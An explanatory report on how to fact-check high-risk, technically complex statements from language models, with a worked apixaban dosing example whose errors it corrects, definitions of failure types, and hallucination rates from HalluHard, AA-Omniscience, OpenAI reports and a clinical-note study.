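# Fact-checking high-risk and technically complex statements produced by language models: methods and failure rates

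## What is checked and what counts as a failure

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. Doctors, lawyers, engineers, programmers and scientists use these chatbots to draft clinical notes, legal analysis, design advice, code and research summaries. Some statements in those drafts are false. Fact-checking a draft means picking out the statements that somebody may rely on and finding out whether they are true, without treating assurances in the model's output as evidence.

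A statement is high-risk if a person who acts on it when it is false could suffer or cause serious harm. Examples include statements about drug doses, filing deadlines and the load a beam can carry. A statement is technically complex if judging it takes expertise, a comparison of several sources, or a calculation. A statement can have one property without the other. A foreign country's emergency telephone number is high-risk, but anybody can look it up. A specialist may need a week to establish who first proved a lemma in topology, but a mistake would harm nobody. Checking is hardest when a statement has both properties, because the person about to act on it often cannot tell that it is wrong. Checking such statements is also slow. For *HALLUHARD*, a test of long answers in law, medicine, research and programming, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduate students judge about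 120 statements from ten answers to research questions. The students needed around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first.

A language model learns grammar, tone and professional style from the same text that supplies its facts, and it can reproduce the style when it lacks the facts, so good prose is not evidence that a statement is true. Readers also go by cues other than the facts. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some correct and some not. Labels showing the chatbot's confidence or its sources shifted first impressions slightly, but the shift disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. In interviews for the same study, one user took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer.

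*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports the related result that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. It also cites earlier work in which longer answers raised users' trust even when they were less accurate. A model's stated confidence is not much more reliable as a guide. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families gave their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to between roughly 198% and 315% when each option appeared as the model's own answer. These are fairly small or old models, and the strongest current ones may do better, but a stated confidence still needs checking.

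### An answer about a blood thinner

Suppose a doctor asks a model what dose of apixaban, a drug that hinders blood clotting, to give a woman of 82. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes, and no heart-valve disease. She weighs 58 kg. Her blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.6 mg/dL. The question also mentions that she takes itraconazole for a fungal infection. The model's answer reads:

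> Apixaban lowers the risk of stroke in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation. This patient's estimated creatinine clearance is 35 mL/min. Apixaban needs a dose reduction only when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min (2023 ACC/AHA/ACCP/HRS Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation). Her recommended dose is therefore 5 mg twice daily.

This answer is constructed, but the mistake in it is common. *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing*, an analysis of English health records from 2022 and 2023, covers apixaban and other DOACs. Among patients with atrial fibrillation and a recorded creatinine clearance, 2.7% received a higher dose than recommended and 11.1% received a lower one, for a total of 13.8%.

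Only the first sentence of the answer is true. Creatinine clearance is the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, and doctors usually estimate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. For a woman, the formula is (140 − age) × weight in kilograms × 0.85, divided by 72 × creatinine. This patient's figures give 24.8 mL/min, not 35.

The rule in the third sentence is also wrong. According to the drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised April 2025), the usual dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily. It drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine clearance is not part of this rule. This patient meets all three conditions, so the recommendation of 5 mg is double what she should get.

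The dose was wrong only because the rule and the clearance were both wrong. Correcting either one would have given the right dose, 2.5 mg. A checker who compares only final doses could miss the false rule across many patients, because it can still give the correct dose.

The answer also fails to mention itraconazole, which raises the level of apixaban in the blood. Under the FDA label, prescribers should halve a 5 mg dose for patients on itraconazole and avoid the combination in patients whose dose is already 2.5 mg. So "2.5 mg twice daily" would still have been incomplete without a warning against giving the two drugs together. General knowledge of drug classes is not enough to get this right, because the antibiotic clarithromycin acts on the same enzyme and transport protein, yet the label requires no adjustment for it. The answer is high-risk because too much apixaban can cause serious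 and sometimes fatal bleeding.

### Names for what goes wrong

A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false and that someone can check on its own. The apixaban answer contains four, one per sentence. The last is a recommendation, but it counts as a claim because a checker can compare "the recommended dose for her" with the drug label.

A *reference failure* occurs when the cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it, for example by giving the wrong year or the wrong issuing societies. The apixaban answer passes this test because the guideline is real, and the American Heart Association and three other professional bodies did issue it.

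A *content failure* occurs when the source exists but does not contain what the claim attributes to it, so confirming that the source exists will not catch the error. That happened here. The guideline's table of doses by kidney function lists apixaban at 5 or 2.5 mg twice daily in every column, from a clearance above 95 mL/min down to patients on dialysis, and a footnote gives the same two-out-of-three test as the label. Nothing in the table supports a cut-off at 30 mL/min. Fan and colleagues give an example from research writing. A model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that stay the same over time.

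An *omission* is something the answer needed to include but did not, such as the itraconazole warning. Omissions are hard to check for because the answer contains no statement to verify, so the checker has to know, or work out, what a complete answer would have contained.

An *abstention* is a refusal to answer or a statement such as "I don't know." If the response had been that the dose could not be determined without the current label, it would have been little help to the doctor but safer for the patient than the answer above.

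*Hallucination* is a loosely defined term. It broadly means a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support, but studies differ on which of the two they count. Fan and colleagues count only lack of support, so a claim is a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails. They treat errors of reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, as a separate fault. By that definition, the miscalculated 35 mL/min is not a hallucination. A test that marks answers against a reference solution would count it, whether or not the citation was real. Readers therefore need to know which definition a study uses to interpret its hallucination figure.

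A claim can be true but unsupported. If the model had recommended 2.5 mg and cited a paper that does not exist, the dose would match the label but the claim would have no support. A claim can also be false even though a real source supports it, when that source is out of date, mistaken or written for other circumstances.

A checker has to settle which authority applies to the patient before calling a dose right or wrong, because dosing rules differ between sources. The European product text for apixaban, available in the Dutch medicines database Geneesmiddeleninformatiebank, sets a dose of 2.5 mg for atrial fibrillation patients with a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min, in addition to a rule based on age, weight and creatinine. The model's false rule is therefore partly right in Europe, where a clearance below 30 does call for the lower dose, but the word "only" is wrong because the second rule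 can also call for it. The Australian product information on the Medicines Australia site rules the drug out for patients with a clearance below 25 mL/min. This patient's clearance is 24.8, so she should not receive the drug under the Australian rule, but rounding her clearance to 25 would remove that restriction.

Errors can also be grouped into *severity tiers* by what would happen if someone acted on them. The doubled dose belongs in a high tier and a misspelled guideline title in a low one.

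### Terms for the checking itself

A *checker* is any person, program or model that passes or flags a claim. A *false pass* is a wrong claim that the checker accepts, and a *false alarm* is a correct claim that it flags. A program would have produced a false pass if it had searched the European text for "apixaban" and "30 mL/min", found something close and accepted the model's third sentence. An overcautious reviewer might raise a false alarm by flagging the sentence about stroke.

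Suppose a checker reviews 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The *base rate*, the share of claims that are wrong before any checking, is 10%. The checker catches 15 of the 20 errors and also flags 9 of the 180 correct claims, so it makes 5 false passes and 9 false alarms. It passes 176 claims in total. The *residual error*, the share of passed claims that are still wrong, is 5 out of 176, or 2.8%. It is accurate to say either that this checker misses a quarter of all errors or that 97% of the claims it passes are correct.

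In practice, nobody knows in advance which claims are wrong, so nobody can count the false passes directly. One remedy is to measure the checker with *known-answer claims*, claims whose truth is already known, hidden among the others. If the checker accepts 5 of 20 false dosing rules planted in the batch, a first estimate is that it also accepts about a quarter of real errors of the same kind.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

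Published hallucination rates use different denominators, so the same apixaban answer can produce several rates. Three of its four claims are false, which gives a rate of 75% per claim. The rate per response is 100%, because the one response contains an error. Per-claim rates exclude the missing itraconazole warning because an omission is not a claim.

Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of "extracted and verifiable" claims, which gave a rate of about 30% for the best setup they tried. Their procedure extracts only claims that come with a reference. In the apixaban answer, that includes only the third sentence, so the wrong clearance and the wrong dose are not counted. For programming questions, where citations are rare, they score each response as a whole, so their average across the four fields combines rates per claim with a rate per response.

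Per-claim and per-response error rates can differ widely. The ten responses the students judged contained about 12 claims each. If 5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, 46% of such responses would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹²). In practice, errors tend to cluster because one wrong premise leads to other errors, so the real share would be lower than 46%, though still well above 5%.

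A third denominator causes the most confusion. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The original version had 6,000 short questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without web search or other tools and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then sorts each answer into one of four classes. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an answer that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

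Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three published measures are:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The last formula excludes correct answers and gives the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions, which measures how often the model guesses when it does not know.

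*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition from Artificial Analysis, keeps this formula and drops questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of wrong answers, 12 per 100 questions, which leaves 9 abstentions or partial answers. The hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or about 57%, though the exact value could be from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. This rate is almost five times the share of wrong answers among all questions, because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

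By comparison, a hypothetical model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest in the current table. It would give wrong answers to 4% of the other 50 questions, or 2 questions.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
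| GPT-5, high effort (original questions, 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Imagined cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 4% |
| Model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The GPT-5 row, calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues reported in 2025, shows how the hallucination rate understates progress. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the number of wrong answers fell by about three quarters, even though the question set became harder. The hallucination rate fell by less than a third, because the number of questions the model could not answer also fell.

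A low rate is not evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models, has the third-lowest rate in the v1.1 table, at 8%. In September 2026, an even smaller model had the lowest rate in the table for the previous edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model that abstained from every question would have a rate of 0%. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked fourth against the 36 models in the 2025 paper, since only three scored above zero.

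Even specialist writers get the denominator wrong. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The same passage gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. For every 100 questions there are 46 of these, and 88% of 46 is about 40 wrong answers. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which matches the reported net score of 13 to within rounding. An answer that repeated the article's definition would be false even though it cited a real source.

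For someone about to act on an answer, the more useful figure is the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. For Fable 5.2 it is 12 or 13%, depending on how many of the 9 remaining responses were abstentions. Whether Fable 5.2 is a better choice than the cautious model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, which gives Fable 5.2 a score of 67 and the cautious model 48. If a wrong answer does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model is the better choice, and for a drug dose the ratio could easily be higher.

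## How often answers to professional questions are wrong

A grader can mark short recall questions, such as those in AA-Omniscience, against a key, but lawyers, doctors and researchers more often want an explanation with sources and then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to measure errors in conversations of that kind. In their best result, a model with web search failed on about 30% of the items they checked, compared with 60% for the same model without search. OpenAI has reported much lower rates for its own models, often below 5%, but it used different questions and defined failure differently.

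### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier Stanford University test of legal research tools, and another 50 resemble questions from past California bar exams. The medical questions draw on official guidelines, such as the treatment guidance NICE issues for England's health service. The research questions draw on the abstracts of scientific papers, half with between 5 and 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues avoided recent guidelines and papers, so most of this material was probably in the models' training data.

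Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers an opening question. After each of the first two answers, a second model writes a natural follow-up question, which the model under test answers with the whole conversation as context. The questions come with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A program then picks out the claims with citations. An automated judge looks up and reads each cited source, then decides whether it exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, medicine and research, and took up to five claims from each answer. That gives at most 1,500 claims per field for each model setting (100 × 3 × 5). The judge marks each of the 600 programming answers per setting as a whole.

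The judging is strict. If a legal citation gives a year, court or page number that does not match the record, the reference fails, even if a lawyer could easily identify the case. If the source supports only part of the claim, the content fails. Abstentions and sources that the judge cannot open for technical reasons do not count as failures.

A failed claim can still be true, so the percentages below are usually higher than the share of false statements.

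### Rates from memory and with web search

| % failing | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
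| Gemini 3 Pro, from memory | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, from memory | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

GPT-5.2-thinking is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason through a problem before answering. Fan and colleagues could not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. The Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, whose weights anyone can download, averaged between 76% and 80% from memory.

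Search helped most in research and medicine, where it cut Opus 4.5's failures by about two thirds and GPT-5.2-thinking's by about a third. In law, it helped Opus 4.5 somewhat but did not help GPT-5.2-thinking. In programming, it halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate, while Opus 4.5's rose by 3.3 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 600 answers. Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average failure rate, but GPT-5.2-thinking did better in programming.

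All of these models date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced them with stronger ones. The average failure rate without reasoning or search had already fallen from 71.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 that December, so today's leading models probably fail less often than those in the table. The differences between fields and between kinds of failure may hold for longer than the percentages, because those differences depend partly on which facts appear widely online.

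Smaller models also had higher error rates than larger ones of the same generation. GPT-5-nano averaged 85.1%, GPT-5-mini 75.9% and the standard GPT-5 71.8%. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 followed the same order, at 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%. A flagship model's error rate is therefore a poor guide for a firm that uses a cheap model for routine drafting.

### Law

In one of HalluHard's legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother, 1,000 miles away, and the model must say whether the witness may testify to that. Many textbooks explain the rule, so a model can often get the law right from memory. This may be why error rates for legal answers from memory are well below those in medicine and research. It is harder to name an authority for the rule and describe that authority correctly,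 including any page number given.

The lowest failure rate for cited legal claims in the study was 25.7%, which GPT-5.2 reached when answering from memory at its highest reasoning setting. Both models with search had higher failure rates at their default settings.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the Stanford study that supplied most of these questions, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Such tools search a legal publisher's own database of cases and statutes before a model writes the answer, and some legal publishers had advertised the results as free of hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database.

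Those tests took place in 2024, and the products have changed since. The results also do not show that general models in 2025 were worse than legal tools a year earlier, because the two studies scored errors differently. Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers, while Fan and colleagues scored single claims over three turns and counted a reference as wrong if even one detail was wrong.

### Medicine and the research literature

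When answering from memory, every model in HalluHard failed on at least 72% of its medical claims and at least 75% of its research claims. Research claims failed either because the reference failed or because the reference was correct but the source did not support the claim. Fan and colleagues report the rate of reference failures and the overall failure rate, and the difference between them is the rate of the second kind of failure.

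| Research questions, % of claims | Reference fails | Reference correct, content fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing nonexistent papers or getting a paper's details wrong. GPT-5.2-thinking gained little else from search, as the share of its claims that misdescribed a correctly cited paper only fell from 47.2% to 46.2%. Someone who checked only that each paper existed would therefore have caught fewer of the failed claims when the models used search. The share caught would have dropped from 37% to 12% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 46% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

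Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to have learned papers' titles than their detailed findings, because titles appear all over the internet while the findings appear only in the full text. Search did not always supply the findings, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because it cited far more encyclopedia-type sources, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read and describe correctly, but they are weaker evidence for clinical or scientific decisions, so a lower failure rate achieved by citing them is not a full measure of quality.

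OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians, up from 60.5 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders award points when an answer meets criteria in a marking scheme. An answer can lose points for an omission as well as for a false statement, so the missing 35.3 points are not an error rate.

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points from the score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which took about 3.5 points off its raw score of 68.2. The company revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs.

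### Software

For programming, HalluHard counts three kinds of invention. The first is a command to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that does not exist, such as "pandas-pro". The second is an import, the line that loads a package into a program, for a package that does not exist or a nonexistent part of a real one. The third is a call to a function that does not exist, or to a real function with an invented option. For example, a model might add an option called ignore_comments to Python's json.loads function, which reads JSON data and does not accept that option.

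A single invention makes the whole answer fail. Invented function calls were more common than invented packages or imports. The likely reason, as with research papers, is that package names appear widely, while the exact behavior of a function is often described only in its documentation.

The language made a difference as well. Fan and colleagues tested Python, which is very widely used, alongside R, Scala and Elixir.

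| % of answers with an invention | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 22.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, from memory | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 11.3 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, from memory | 56.7 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 84.7 |

Python had the lowest rate in nearly every setting, which fits the idea that models invent more when they have less training data in a language. Each rate is based on about 150 answers, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Reasoning mode lowered GPT-5's rate from 63.3% to 41.3% in Scala and from 62.0% to 48.7% in Elixir, but raised it from 28.7% to 34.7% in Python.

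Running the code exposes many of these inventions, because the computer reports that the package or function is missing. But an attacker can register an invented package name and publish malicious code under it, which the installation command will then install. HalluHard does not test for code that runs but gives the wrong result, so its programming rates leave out the errors that are hardest to notice.

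### Engineering and other safety-critical industries

HalluHard has no questions on nuclear power, aviation, structural design, chemical safety or electrical work, and its rates for other fields are a poor guide to these. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate when answering from memory ranged from 25.7% in programming to 85.6% in medicine, so the field can matter more than the choice of model. The best model may also differ by field. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, models from three developers led the six subject areas in the first round of AA-Omniscience.

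Error rates in engineering may well be substantial. Content failures were common in HalluHard when the relevant detail appeared only in the full text of a document. Engineering requirements are often found only in the full text of long standards, maintenance manuals and manufacturers' data sheets. Publishers sell many standards instead of posting them online, so an ordinary web search can't reach them. A model may be able to state a standard's title and purpose, but not the value in a particular table or the exception in a footnote.

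HalluHard also leaves out reasoning errors. Engineering advice involves many calculations, so an engineering version would need a separate arithmetic test to give a useful error rate.

A firm can get a more relevant error rate by testing the model it plans to use on questions from its own completed projects, where engineers have already established the answers.

### Longer conversations, reasoning effort and obscure facts

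In law, medicine and research, failure rates generally rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model building on its own earlier mistakes, which remain in its input for later answers. They often found the same wrong citation in several answers. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of its 166 wrong first-turn references (about 20%), compared with 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus 4.5.

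Repetition that rare cannot explain much of an increase on its own. The questions may also have become harder. The model that wrote the legal follow-ups had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and specific questions call for details that models are more likely to get wrong. Programming showed the opposite trend. Those conversations started with broad requests to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. For a user, the risk of error depends on whether the next question asks for more detail or for a smaller job. Starting a new conversation would remove the old mistakes from the model's context but would not make a detailed question easier.

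More reasoning did not always help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its non-reasoning model.

Models write more at higher effort. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. HalluHard samples a fixed number of claims from each answer, so its error rate does not reflect this growth. At the same error rate, a longer answer contains more wrong claims for the reader to find. Temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, made almost no difference to the error rate. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1.

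In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about things that were obscure or did not exist. For art and research, they used the same question templates for obscure real items (works by little-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations) and made-up ones, so they could compare the two directly. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and give wrong answers on the obscure ones.

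The proposed explanation is that obscure titles appear rarely in the training data and invented ones not at all, so the model has some chance of guessing right about an obscure title, and training may have rewarded guessing. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained more often, especially on the obscure items, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often.

People often test a chatbot before trusting it by asking about a made-up court case or drug and checking whether it treats the case or drug as real. Questions about real but obscure items with known answers are a better test, because a model can pass the first test and still guess the dose of a real drug that is rarely prescribed.

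### OpenAI's figures for its own models

In 2025, OpenAI published two charts of hallucination rates for GPT-5 and some of its older models. The tests, LongFact and FActScore, ask for long answers about well-documented subjects, and graders check the individual facts. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 0.6% to 5.7%. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, where the models had to answer from memory, shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7%. The highest rate in both charts was on FActScore, which asks for biographies. The drop from 37.7% to 5.7% probably overstates the benefit of search somewhat, because the chart with browsing covers five models and the other covers seven.

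OpenAI has also tested its models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access. According to the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The rate of incorrect claims had risen between the two previous versions, from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

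Claimer's *Public evidence library* records an OpenAI statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. That is a large improvement, but a doctor or lawyer can't tell from a percentage reduction how many errors remain. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.475%.

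OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on real, de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings, which use little reasoning. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations prone to hallucination.

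The choice of conversations affects the results in two other ways. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models whose errors users reported, the test includes questions it had already got wrong, and almost any other model would look better by comparison. The test also includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it is less likely to contain a plausible false statement that a layperson would accept, such as one about a drug interaction. Progress on reported errors is therefore weaker evidence of progress on the errors that experts worry about most.

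OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark" that it does not define. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from launch day and found that the rates had changed to 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the next day, both were back at their original values.

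The company told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version and test setup. A variation of a few points would be nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin of error. With 500 independent items, a measured rate of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 6%. With 5,000, the range would be about 3.7% to 4.8%. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor in both versions of the page, so the improvement is more credible than either exact rate.

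### Why published rates run from under 1% to over 90%

The rates above range from 0.6%, in OpenAI's chart of results with browsing, to 96.9%, for GPT-5-nano on HalluHard's research questions. Differences between models explain only part of that range, because the rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking alone span most of it.

| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Rate |
|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, prompts like ordinary ChatGPT use | 0.8% |
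| Responses with a major error, same kind of prompts | 5.8% |
| Programming answers with an invention, web search | 15.8% |
| Cited legal claims that fail, from memory | 33.5% |
| Cited research claims that fail, web search | 52.6% |
| Cited research claims that fail, from memory | 75.3% |

How often answers are wrong depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. Most everyday questions are about things that many websites explain, and LongFact's topics are also well documented. Fan and colleagues looked for questions that would stay hard, because older tests had become too easy. GPT-5 with search, for example, answered about 95% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly. Their error rates describe difficult professional questions and would be much too high for a question about the boiling point of ethanol, while OpenAI's rates for ordinary prompts would underestimate the risk of error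 on a question about an exception in a treatment guideline.

The effect of search access is easier to isolate because HalluHard tests the same models with and without it. On the research questions, search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 84.0% to 29.6%. The benefit depends on whether the model can open the source that has the answer and whether it describes that source accurately.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. OpenAI's tests count factual errors, while HalluHard counts lack of support. The 0.8% and 52.6% rates come from different questions as well as different definitions, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes to the gap. Separating the two effects would require judging the same answers for both truth and support.

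The last factor is whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In Aigazine's figures, the error rate was 0.8% per claim, while 5.8% of responses contained a major error. If both figures are right, the responses averaged at least seven claims each.

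## How often supplied records and documents are misreported

HalluHard and OpenAI's tests measure how well models state facts they must remember or look up, but in much professional work the user supplies the facts. For example, a doctor uses software that has the model write a note from a consultation transcript, or a lawyer pastes in a contract for the model to summarize. The model only has to restate the supplied text, so error rates are usually much lower. In one large study of clinical notes, 1.47% of sentences had no support in the transcript, while the best setup in HalluHard failed on about 30% of claims.

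Part of that gap comes from which statements are counted. HalluHard counts only cited claims in answers to hard questions, while a clinical note consists largely of plain statements such as "cough for three days", all of which add to the denominator.

Studies of how models report supplied material generally count only statements that the material does not support. If a patient misremembered a dose and the model's note repeated it, the error would not count as a hallucination.

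Omissions matter more in summaries than in answers to open questions, because people read a summary in place of the original. If a note mentions no allergy, the next doctor may assume that the patient has none. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI in routine care, gives an allergy and an earlier failed treatment as examples of what a fluent summary can leave out.

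### Notes written from consultation transcripts

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 configurations on 25 transcripts each, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. The configurations differed mainly in the prompt and the processing steps, but in one, clinicians wrote the notes for comparison.

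Two doctors reviewed each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences and rated 84 of them (44%) as major. Eighty-two were fabrications, or information that appeared nowhere in the transcript. Another 56 were negations, which contradicted a relevant fact. The remaining 53 mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that the transcript did not support. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for patients and colleagues.

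Omissions were more common than hallucinations. The notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. A larger share of the hallucinations were major, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true per error, but the average note had 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations. A checker who looked only for false statements would have missed 77% of the major errors.

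The hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the notes, but the omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts include greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so the share of relevant information omitted was higher than 3.45%. Checking for omissions also takes more reading, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

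Error counts varied widely between configurations, although the model stayed the same:

| Errors in 25 notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | All omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 138 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 235 |
| Structured prompt with revised style rules | 1 | 10 | 84 |
| Fixed data fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Total hallucinations rose from 9 with the structured prompt to 54 when the model listed the facts first, possibly because the extra step gave it another chance to lose or distort a fact. The revised style rules told the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to keep any quantities mentioned. An error rate therefore depends on the prompt and workflow as well as the model, so a hospital that changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

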